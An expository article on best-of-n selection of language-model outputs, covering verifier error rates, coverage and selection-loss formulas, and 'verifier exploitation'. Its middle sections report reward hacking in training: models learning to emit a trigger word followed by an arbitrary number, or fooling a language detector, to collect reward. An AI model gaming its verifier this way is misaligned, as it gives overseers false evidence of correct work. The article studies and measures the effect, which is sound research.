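# Verifier error and verifier exploitation in best-of-n selection of model outputs

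## How best-of-n selection works

Best-of-n selection, also called rejection sampling or reranking, is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same question, a verifier scores or checks each one, and the system returns one of them. The method works because a language model picks each word partly at random, so it may well get a question right on one attempt after getting it wrong on another. The verifier, which can be a person or a program, has to recognise the correct answer.

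*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes sampling many candidate solutions and keeping one as a standard way to raise the accuracy of models and agents. The coding tool Cursor has a setting that gives one task to several models in parallel and lets the user pick the best result, according to the forum thread *Can someone explain what this Use Multiple Models toggle actually does*. The user is the verifier in this case, although the verifier is usually software.

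### From n candidates to one answer

The system sends the model the same question n times, with the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the word choice is) above zero so that the attempts differ. Each result is called a candidate. In the plain version, no candidate influences another. The verifier then gives each candidate a score or a verdict of accept or reject, and a selection rule uses these to choose the shipped answer.

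Two rules are common. Under the top-score rule, the system ships the candidate with the highest score. Under the random-among-accepted rule, it draws one of the accepted candidates with equal chances, and if the verifier accepted none it ships nothing, which counts as a failure. Test suites usually go with the random draw, since candidates that pass every test leave nothing to rank them by. A verifier that produces fine-grained scores can work with either rule, once someone fixes a threshold above which a score counts as acceptance. (Majority voting, a close relative, ships the most common final answer and needs no verifier at all.)

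In best-of-n selection, generation determines which solutions are available and verification determines which one is returned (*LLM-as-an-Improver*, 2026). A verifier may produce a lot of information about a candidate, but a system that only selects uses it just to rank candidates. Such a system cannot repair them, so if all n are wrong, its output is wrong too.

### Four kinds of verifier and their mistakes

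For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, short scripts that run the candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. A program that sorts every list correctly except an empty one will pass if nobody wrote a test with an empty list. Tests also reject some correct programs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the tests from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed. One reason was that some problems allowed several correct outputs but their tests accepted only one.

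An answer checker compares the candidate's final answer with a reference answer. It takes little compute and is fairly reliable for numerical answers, but it can only be used where someone already has the answer, mostly in benchmarks and training. The reference can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found one wrong reference answer among 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. That question was also the only one of the 128 for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, never produced the reference answer in 10,000 attempts. A checker will also pass a right number reached by bad reasoning, as Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. This is a mistake only if the user wanted the reasoning and not just the number.

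A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score answers, using either human preferences between answers or examples of right and wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs, a verifier, on right and wrong solutions and published a few of its errors. In one, the verifier rated a solution to a word problem about jewels as correct, even though the solution subtracted 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of the price of a gold one.

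A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to say whether a candidate answer to a question is correct. It needs no special training. It may accept a solution that reads smoothly but skips a case. Adding a second judge gives little protection, because judges often accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

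Proof checkers, which verify formal proofs mechanically, come closest to checking correctness directly, but few subjects have anything comparable. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that without such a checker, verifiers score a proxy for correctness that a wrong answer can still pass.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct. No selection rule can pick a correct answer more often than that, so coverage is the natural benchmark.

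Take a single question and let p be the model's solve rate on it, meaning the chance that one candidate is correct. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, and n independent candidates are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. So

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.27 this gives 27% for one candidate, 79% for five and 96% for ten.

Average coverage over a whole benchmark rises much more slowly than this suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model, solves the average problem in a 128-problem sample of MATH (a benchmark of competition mathematics) 27% of the time. Iyengar calculates from the measured solve rates that its coverage at ten candidates is 61%, compared with the 96% expected if every problem had a 27% solve rate. On 44 of the 128 problems, the model almost never succeeds, so ten attempts help very little.

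A made-up benchmark shows the arithmetic. Suppose half the questions have a solve rate of 50% and the other half 4%, so that the average is again 27%. Ten candidates bring the easy half to 99.9% coverage and the hard half only to 34%, and the average is 67%. The easy questions reach their limit early, and the further candidates spent on them buy nothing that could make up for the hard ones. (In mathematical terms, 1 − (1 − p)^n is concave in p for n above 1, so its average over unequal questions always falls below its value at the average p.)

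How slowly coverage rises at large n depends on how many very hard questions there are. On each question, the chance that every candidate fails shrinks exponentially with n, but the benchmark average often follows a power law, which is far slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two are compatible and shows when this happens. If the density of solve rates p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), then the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as n^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse holds too. When coverage is high, this logarithm is nearly the same as the average failure rate. In the simplest case, solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). Halving it then takes roughly twice as many candidates, whereas one extra candidate is enough on a single question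 with p = 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues saw both exponential decline on each problem and a power law in the average in data from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems.

### Error rates and selection loss

Two rates measure how well an accept/reject verifier separates right from wrong. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. In Iyengar's figures for the eight judges on MATH-500, the average true-positive rate is 93% and the average false-positive rate is 51%.

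These rates depend on both the verifier and the model whose candidates it checks. HumanEval is a set of small programming tasks with unit tests. A larger test suite for the same tasks can serve as a trusted check, meaning a more reliable test that is not used in the selection. Judged by the larger suite, the original tests pass 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Any false-positive rate above zero limits what accept/reject selection can achieve, however large n gets. The two rates also don't fully describe a verifier's errors, because a verifier that errs at random and one that favours a certain style of wrong answer can have the same rates but do different damage.

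Shipped accuracy is the probability that the shipped answer is correct. Selection loss is coverage minus shipped accuracy. Since the shipped answer can be correct only if at least one candidate is correct, selection loss is the probability that the model produced a correct answer but the system did not ship one.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured selection from 32 candidates per GSM8K question, all generated by a small model. A single candidate was correct 20.9% of the time, and coverage was 77.2%. With a perfect verifier, the accuracy of the selected answers equaled coverage, a loss of zero. Flipping 10% of that verifier's verdicts reduced accuracy to 53.1%, a loss of 24 points. A verifier that checked only the answer's format reached 21.3%, a loss of 56 points and about the same as choosing blindly.

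### One question, five candidates

A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives 3 pens to each of 14 pupils. How many pens are left? The answer is 60 − 42 = 18. Suppose a model writes five candidates and a reward model, with an acceptance threshold of 0.5, gives them the following invented scores.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Correct? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 − 42 | 18 | yes | 0.71 | accept |
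| B | 60 − 14, in full sentences | 46 | no | 0.83 | accept |
| C | none, just the number | 18 | yes | 0.42 | reject |
| D | 60 − 3 | 57 | no | 0.35 | reject |
| E | 50 − 42, after a slip in 5 × 12 | 8 | no | 0.18 | reject |

The top-score rule selects B, which is wrong because it gives each pupil one pen. The random-among-accepted rule chooses between A and B, so it selects a correct answer half the time. That is slightly better than a random pick from all five candidates, which would be correct two times in five. On this set, the verifier's true-positive rate is 1/2 (it accepts A but not C) and its false-positive rate is 1/3 (it accepts B but not D or E). Because the set contains a correct candidate, the selection loss is 1 under the top-score rule and 1/2 under the random-among-accepted rule.

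The scores are informative, since correct candidates average 0.57 and wrong ones 0.45. But the top-score rule succeeds only when the best-scoring correct candidate beats the best-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds its analysis from this condition. Here the rule fails because the best correct candidate scores 0.71 and the best wrong one 0.83. A stricter threshold doesn't help with these candidates either. At 0.8 only B, which is wrong, survives, while a threshold of 0.4 lets C back in and raises the chance that a random draw is correct to two in three. With another set of candidates, the stricter threshold could easily do better.

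### Origins

The modern form of best-of-n selection owes much to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who built the GSM8K dataset in 2021 because language models were bad at school mathematics. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the problems for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied and lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on the labels. At test time the system generated 100 candidates and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. A small verifier paired with a large generator also did better than the reverse, so they guessed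 that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

When they tried larger n, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall, although coverage can only go up. They explained that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The evidence is a single curve for the 6-billion-parameter model, but it fits Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies this idea to best-of-n selection, where the verifier's score is the measure and choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates makes it the target.

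Three years later Brown and colleagues raised n to 10,000 and measured separately whether a correct candidate exists (coverage) and whether a selection method can find it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same unit tests that would select a candidate also decided whether an issue was solved, so the selection loss was zero by construction. (In 11.3% of the issues the tests gave inconsistent results on the same program.) Math word problems had no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000, but the largest accuracy gain from any of the three methods over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. For that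 method, the selection loss grew from 42 points to 57.

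## Random error, systematic error and exploitation

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers may accept a random tenth of them, or it may accept the ones that come with a page of confident working. In the second case, the 10% rate holds only for the current mix of answers. A model that writes confident working more often will get more wrong answers accepted, and if the verifier also scores these answers highly, choosing the top-scoring answer will tend to select them.

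### Two kinds of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. This is usually modeled as a verifier that reverses its verdict with a fixed probability. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the question or the response, such as whether the response contains a certain word or comes close to the right number. When the model's answers change, the false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same if errors are random but change if they are systematic.

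They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model (called the "policy" in papers on this training) answers questions, a verifier marks the answers right or wrong, and the algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. They trained two small open models on sums of long decimal numbers, where the true answer is always available, and deliberately added known errors to the verifier. With an error-free verifier, Qwen3-1.7B ended up solving 85.6% of test questions in a single attempt. Accuracy fell only to 82.2% when the verifier accepted a random half of the wrong answers. It fell to 0.6% when the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "python", because the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly put it in front of sound working, and accuracy fell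 to 64.3%.

The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. When they removed one side of that interval, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse, probably because the wrong answers it still accepted were all off in the same direction. The errors were planted in an arithmetic task, so the results don't show how common such failures are in practice.

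### From training to selection

A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but it cannot learn to trigger a random one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The same flaw can therefore harm one model but not another. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that rewarded the word did not harm it. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any response within a narrow range of lengths, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% in most runs.

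In best-of-n selection no model is learning, so nothing has to be reinforced. The search over n candidates does the work instead. Exploitation then needs only two things: a wrong candidate with a favoured feature has to turn up in the pool, and it has to outrank the correct candidates. (Under the random-among-accepted rule it only has to be accepted and then win the draw.)

The first requirement is often easier to meet than the one for training. The phrase "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of one untrained model's outputs, and those outputs were worse than average. When Egashira and colleagues made this phrase a trigger, training did not amplify it. The model learned to answer correctly without it and did about as well as with a clean verifier. A model that only supplies candidates keeps producing the phrase. If it occurs in 5.9% of candidates on every question, a pool of 32 contains at least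 one with probability 1 − 0.941^32, or 86%. A verifier that gave the phrase the highest score would select such an answer on most questions, although the same flaw had almost no effect in training.

Unlike training, selection cannot make a feature more common among the candidates. If the feature occurs in one candidate in 10,000, best-of-32 sampling will produce it about once in 300 questions.

Whether the candidate outranks the correct ones depends on how much the feature adds to its score. In the example with the pens, the wrong candidate B scored 0.83 and the best correct candidate 0.71. If B's full sentences added 0.2 to its score, it would have lost without them, so this is verifier exploitation. If they added only 0.1, B would have won anyway with 0.73, and the verifier's mistake comes from something else.

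### Is "exploitation" the right word?

The word "exploitation" suggests somebody who notices a weakness and takes advantage of it. In best-of-n, the model writes its candidates without seeing any scores, and the selection rule just picks the one with the highest score, so neither does this. One could fairly object that the word implies the model is at fault for a flaw in the verifier, and that it may lead engineers to look for cheating where there is none.

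In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use the term "reward hacking" for plain best-of-n and describe responses that "exploit" the reward model. In their account, a reward model is roughly accurate on typical answers, but a larger n brings in more atypical ones, some of which score highly for reasons unrelated to quality. This resembles what *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes into a range in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. Of the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that the overview lists, only the adversarial one requires an opponent with aims of its own.

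A more useful question than intent is whether optimisation selects errors that the model already makes or manufactures new ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this for training. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained small code models with these tests as the reward and used a much larger suite, about 105 tests per task, to find rewarded programs that should have failed. In the main model, their share of all rewarded programs hardly moved, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. (Only about half of these programs turned out to be really wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as defects in the larger suite.)

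Zhang then sampled the untrained models to check 11 error patterns that had persisted through training. For 9 of them, the wrong outputs that passed the original tests showed the same pattern at least as often as after training. So the models were already making these errors before training, and the weak tests failed to catch them. Training for twice as long produced no increase either, although for one of the two model families the runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. Zhang also uses the verb "exploits", but defines it as collecting reward from the flaw.

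Best-of-n can produce a similar effect without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate with one candidate and 59 points above it when the judge chose among 16, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

The same paper has the best evidence that training can create errors. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics and had three judges from different model families assess its answers before and after. After training, all three judges newly accepted 255 answers, and for 117 of these no judge had accepted anything before. A larger sample from the untrained model might have contained some such answers, but a jump this large is hard to explain as just a continuation of the model's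 earlier behavior.

In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the unchanged model, so selection can only pick errors that the model already makes, and sampling the model in advance can reveal them. Zhang drew 16 programs per task before training and measured how many of those passing the original tests failed the larger suite. The result had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where false positives later earned reward. Such an audit should work at least as well for selection, where the model stays the same, but a large n will produce errors too rare for a small audit to catch.

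"Exploitation" is a defensible word if it means only that wrong candidates are selected because they have a feature that raises their verifier score. Used this way, it identifies a cause, which "error" does not, without implying anything about what the model wants.

### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

An error is optimistic if it makes a score too high and pessimistic if it makes it too low. For an accept/reject verifier, these are false positives and false negatives. The direction of an error is a separate matter from whether it is random:

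| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | accepts one wrong answer in ten, by chance | rejects one correct answer in ten, by chance |
| Systematic | accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | rejects every correct answer written in English |

Random pessimistic errors harm best-of-n much less than random optimistic ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this by deriving best-of-n accuracy from the two error rates. Suppose the solve rate is 20%. If the verifier rejects a random half of the correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one, then 32 candidates yield at least one acceptance 97% of the time, and whatever it accepts is correct. If it instead accepts every correct candidate and a random half of the wrong ones, wrong candidates outnumber correct ones two to one among those accepted, so the system returns a correct answer about one time in three,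 and drawing more candidates doesn't help.

Extra candidates may not help against systematic pessimistic errors, because they may all have the property that the verifier rejects. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected all answers in English. In training, this only caused a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so if the model writes only in English, the verifier rejects every correct candidate, however large n is.

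Selection also turns unbiased errors into optimistic ones. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which models decisions such as hiring and peer review, explains that among equally good items, the one with the highest score has the largest error in its favour. Economists call this the winner's curse in auctions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a proposed change to a system does harm of size e, and the measurement of its effect has normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. If the developers accept the change only when its measured effect is positive, the noise must have exceeded e, and in those cases it averages 1.53e. An accepted change therefore appears, on average, to bring a gain of about 0.53e when it does harm of e. Similarly, an inflated score on a selected answer does not prove that the verifier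 has a systematic error.

Noise of this kind makes scores too high without necessarily making a high score a bad sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. The expected true quality then rises with the score, by a fraction

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of each additional point. If the two variances are equal, each point of score is worth half a point of quality. A higher score is still better news than a lower one, at least as long as the noise is well behaved and the same for all answers.

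### Borderline cases

A verifier can give the same wrong verdict on a text every time, even though the texts it gets wrong have no feature in common. Such an error is systematic under a literal reading of the definition, because it depends on the response. In selection it behaves like random error, since each new text has its own chance of a wrong verdict and there is no favoured feature for the search to find.

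Random and systematic errors differ when the verifier is run again on the same candidate. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own fixed probability of acceptance. If every wrong candidate has a probability of 0.1, errors are independent across calls, and a majority vote over several calls removes most of them. If a tenth of the wrong candidates have probability 1 and the others 0, the verifier has the same false-positive rate on a single call, but further calls repeat the first verdict. Systematic errors also matter when the model generates the same wrong answer many times, because a verifier that accepts one copy may then accept them all.

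Verifier errors that seem unrelated can share a cause. On the task where Zhang found the most persistent false positives, the audit confirmed 55 programs as wrong, and no two were identical. They all passed because the three or so original tests did not expose their faults, which comparing the program texts alone might not reveal. For selection, such errors count as systematic, because further candidates with the same kind of fault will also pass.

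The other awkward case is noise that is larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. The definition still counts it as random, because it allows the size of a random error to depend on correctness. But the top-score rule selects from the upper end of the distribution, where a wide spread can make up for a low average. Suppose a verifier's scores are normally distributed, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Then 6.7% of wrong answers score above 3, compared with 2.3% of correct ones. If scores have an upper limit, the effect depends on how many wrong answers score just below it.

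*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality. Falling accuracy at large n therefore isn't enough to prove that the verifier favours a particular feature. A wide spread in the scores of wrong answers doesn't rule this out either, since some may well score far higher than others for a reason nobody has looked for. In practice, whether an error counts as random depends on which properties of the answers someone has checked.

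### The same verifier in selection and in training

In the second half of its GSM8K experiment, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* used the same damaged verifiers, with flipped or format-only verdicts, to train a model. The generator was OLMo-2-0425-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, and every version of the verifier chose from the same 32 answers to each of 512 questions. The exact version compared the final answer with the reference, and the format-only version accepted any response with the required answer tags.

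For training, the same verifier versions supplied the reward for 80 steps, and the exact verifier then graded the trained models on 1,319 test questions. The table gives the accuracy of best-of-32 and the share of the attainable gain kept in selection and in training. In selection, the attainable gain is the difference between single-sample accuracy (0.209) and coverage (0.772). In training, it is the improvement from 0.183 to 0.444 with the exact verifier. The last column gives two figures for each damaged version because each was used in two training runs.

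| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Gain kept in selection | Gain kept in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.772 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 | 14% | 61%, 83% (on other questions) |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 | about 0% | not run |
| Format only | 0.213 | about 1% | 30%, 16% |

Flipping 10% of the verdicts thus removed 43% of the attainable gain from selection but did not measurably harm training. Majority voting on the same pool reached 0.455, which was better than selecting with the verifier when 30% of the verdicts were flipped.

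Selection loses so much accuracy because there are so many wrong candidates. For a question with a solve rate of 5%, a pool of 32 contains on average 1.6 correct candidates and 30.4 wrong ones. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, the verifier accepts about 1.4 correct candidates and 3 wrong ones, so the selected answer is correct only about a third of the time, although coverage is 81%. For a question with a solve rate of 50%, the verifier accepts 14.4 correct candidates and 1.6 wrong ones at the same noise level, and the selected answer is correct 90% of the time. Most of the loss comes from hard questions, which are also where selection could improve accuracy most.

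The paper attributes the loss to selection from the top of the ranking, where scores are closest together. That doesn't fit this experiment very well, because the verdicts are only accept or reject, so accepted candidates aren't ranked against each other. The draw among accepted candidates, the basis of Iyengar's success formula, is enough to explain the loss.

Training uses the verdicts differently. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With 10% of verdicts flipped, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, instead of 1 and 0. In general, if c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the flip rate is ε, then

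expected reward = (1 − 2ε)c + ε.

Correct answers still earn more, so training still pushes in the right direction. Subtracting the group's average removes the added ε, and dividing by the group's standard deviation is supposed to remove the factor 1 − 2ε as well. The paper calls this cancellation exact, which is true for the expected reward. But the spread in an actual group of eight includes the flips, and Gupta and Joshi point out that dividing by it introduces a further factor. The remaining scatter averages out over 256 answers per step and 80 steps. A single flipped verdict changes the model slightly and thousands of others outweigh it, whereas in selection one flipped verdict can decide which answer the user receives. The trained model also answered the test questions without the noisy verifier.

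The comparison covers only one model with a billion parameters and one set of school-level problems, and the exact verifier had only one training run, so the 91% and 106% could both be ordinary variation. Selection and training were also scored on different questions, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

The format-only row needs the most careful reading because that verifier was not matched to the noisy ones for error rate. With the same prompt on the GSM8K test questions, 94.2% of the model's responses were well formed and 75.9% were well formed but wrong. The format check therefore accepts about 93% of all wrong answers, while the verifier with 10% flips accepts 10%. A verifier that accepted every correct answer and a random 93% of wrong ones would select about as badly, since only 19% of the answers it accepted would be correct, compared with 18% of all answers. The format check's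 failure in selection is weak evidence about systematic error itself, because nearly all the candidates were well formed and the check could rule out very few of them.

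## How random verifier error limits accuracy

Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, and its errors are random. For any number of candidates n, the chance that the selected answer to a given question is correct then depends only on the solve rate p, the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR). Drawing more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct, which limits accuracy however large n is.

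### The success formula

For a single candidate, the chance that it is correct and the verifier accepts it is

a = TPR · p.

The chance that the verifier accepts it at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

Imagine that the system goes through the n candidates in order and ships the first one the verifier accepts. To ship a correct answer from position i, the verifier must reject the i − 1 earlier candidates and then accept a correct one, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(i−1) · a. Summing this geometric series over all n positions gives

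shipped accuracy = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

Choosing at random among the accepted candidates gives the same accuracy, because the candidates are independent and their order carries no information. Iyengar uses the same idea to prove the formula, giving each candidate a random arrival time and selecting the earliest accepted one.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^n is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Only the first factor depends on n, and it rises toward 1 as n grows. Shipped accuracy therefore never falls as n grows, and it levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling.

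Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and each candidate answer to a question is correct with probability p = 0.3. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.27, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. The ceiling on shipped accuracy is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, and eight candidates already reach 0.77. Coverage at n = 8 is 0.94, so the selection loss is about 18 points. Further candidates can add up to 6 points of coverage but only 3 of shipped accuracy.

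With a single candidate, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.27, below the model's 0.30 without a verifier, because the verifier rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other candidate to return. Iyengar found a larger drop on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a model judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

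If the FPR is zero, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − TPR · p)^n, which is coverage with a lower solve rate, so false negatives only slow the rise to 1. False positives lower accuracy only slightly at small n, but they do lasting damage at large n. Iyengar shows that they lower accuracy by at most n · FPR · (1 − p). With an FPR of 0.1% and eight candidates, that is under one percentage point, so such a verifier can look perfect in a small experiment.

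Accuracy also takes more candidates to level off when the verifier is better. On a question with p = 0.02, accuracy with the verifier above comes within 5% of its ceiling after 25 candidates. Cutting the verifier's FPR to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 0.16 to 0.65, but accuracy then takes 107 candidates to come within 5% of it. If accuracy is still rising, the ceiling may therefore be high, or the system may just not have reached it yet.

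### Why hard questions suffer most

The ceiling is easier to understand in odds, meaning the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds for an accepted answer = (p / (1 − p)) · (TPR / FPR).

The verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor for every question, in this example 0.9/0.1 = 9. At p = 0.3, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a 79% chance of being correct. At p = 0.02, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, or 16%. For very hard questions, the accuracy ceiling is roughly 9p, so it shrinks towards zero as p does. Coverage, by contrast, approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero.

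| Solve rate | Accuracy at n = 8 | Precision ceiling | Coverage at n = 100 | Selection loss at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

At small n, the hardest question fails mostly because there is usually no correct candidate to pick. With eight candidates, its coverage is only 0.15, and the selection loss is just 5 points. The verifier becomes the main limit on accuracy at larger n, once the candidates include a correct answer among many wrong ones. With a TPR of 0.9, a 90% ceiling requires an FPR of at most 4.3% at p = 0.3 and at most 0.2% at p = 0.02.

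A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, which can be far below the ceiling of a question with the average solve rate. In the invented benchmark from earlier, half the questions have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.04, so the average solve rate is 0.27. A question with that solve rate would have a ceiling of 0.77, but the two groups have ceilings of 0.90 and 0.27, which average 0.59. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises coverage on this benchmark from 67% to 99%, but raises shipped accuracy only from 55% to 59%.

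Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made an early version of this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They concluded that if a strong model's accuracy in one attempt is above a weak model's precision ceiling, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, even with unlimited compute. In the table, a model with p = 0.1 can reach at most 50%, so it cannot match a model that solves the question 60% of the time.

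They also noticed that false positives made up a growing share of the results as the number of attempts rose, although the model doesn't get worse on later attempts. The share grows because easy questions yield an accepted answer within a few attempts, so the answers accepted later come mostly from hard questions, where they are more often wrong.

This matters when a wrong answer does harm, for example by introducing a hidden bug, and giving no answer does none. Suppose the harm of a wrong answer on the invented benchmark equals the benefit of a correct one. Each extra candidate then adds a gain on the easy half of the questions and a loss on the hard half. The gain halves with every candidate while the loss shrinks slowly, so the best n is four. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programs for HumanEval. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit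 of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When they set the harm lower, the best number was much higher for some models than for others, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

Mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual grading and found more false positives on harder benchmarks. The gap between automatically and manually graded accuracy persisted as n grew. The higher rate of false positives on harder benchmarks doesn't by itself show that the checker is worse at hard mathematics, because more of the accepted answers will be wrong on harder questions even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

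### Equal error rates, equal accuracy

The success formula depends only on p, TPR and FPR. For given values of these, it gives the same success rate whichever wrong answers the verifier accepts, which may seem to contradict the earlier discussion of systematic error.

Two hypothetical verifiers check answers to the same question, and both accept 90% of the correct ones. The first accepts each wrong answer at random with probability 0.1. The second accepts exactly those wrong answers that contain the phrase "let me verify", which the model puts in 10% of its wrong answers. Under the random-among-accepted rule, both verifiers give the same shipped accuracy at every n. If p = 0.3, that accuracy is 0.77 with eight candidates and approaches 0.79 as n grows.

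This is because the model's sampling supplies the same randomness as the die. Each wrong answer contains the phrase with probability 0.1, independently of the candidates before it. In both cases, each candidate therefore has the same chances of being correct and accepted, wrong and accepted, or rejected. The selection rule uses only the verdicts, so it cannot treat the two cases differently. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove a more general version for graded scores, in which accuracy on a question depends only on the solve rate and on how well the scores separate correct from wrong answers.

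So an exploitable flaw is no worse than random error here, and a reader cannot tell from such a system's accuracy curve which kind of error the verifier makes.

The equality applies to each question separately, so the rates must match on every question, not just on average. Suppose every question has p = 0.3. If the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong answers on each question, the ceiling is 0.79. If it accepts all wrong answers on a tenth of the questions and none on the others, the average false-positive rate is still 10%, but the average ceiling is 0.93. Concentrating the errors on a few questions therefore lowers average accuracy less than spreading them evenly. Real verifiers can be closer to the second case. On CodeContests, Iyengar measured a false-positive rate of zero for most problems and a much higher one for a few.

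Error rates may also vary with difficulty. The model judge that Iyengar tested on software issues was more lenient on easy issues. Estimating its error rates for each issue, instead of using one overall average, cut the error in predicted accuracy from 5.4 to 2.7 points.

The equality no longer holds under three changes to the set-up, one of which is using a graded score. If wrong answers containing the phrase "let me verify" score above all correct ones and the system returns the top-scoring candidate, accuracy at n = 8 is 52% instead of 77%, and it keeps falling as n grows.

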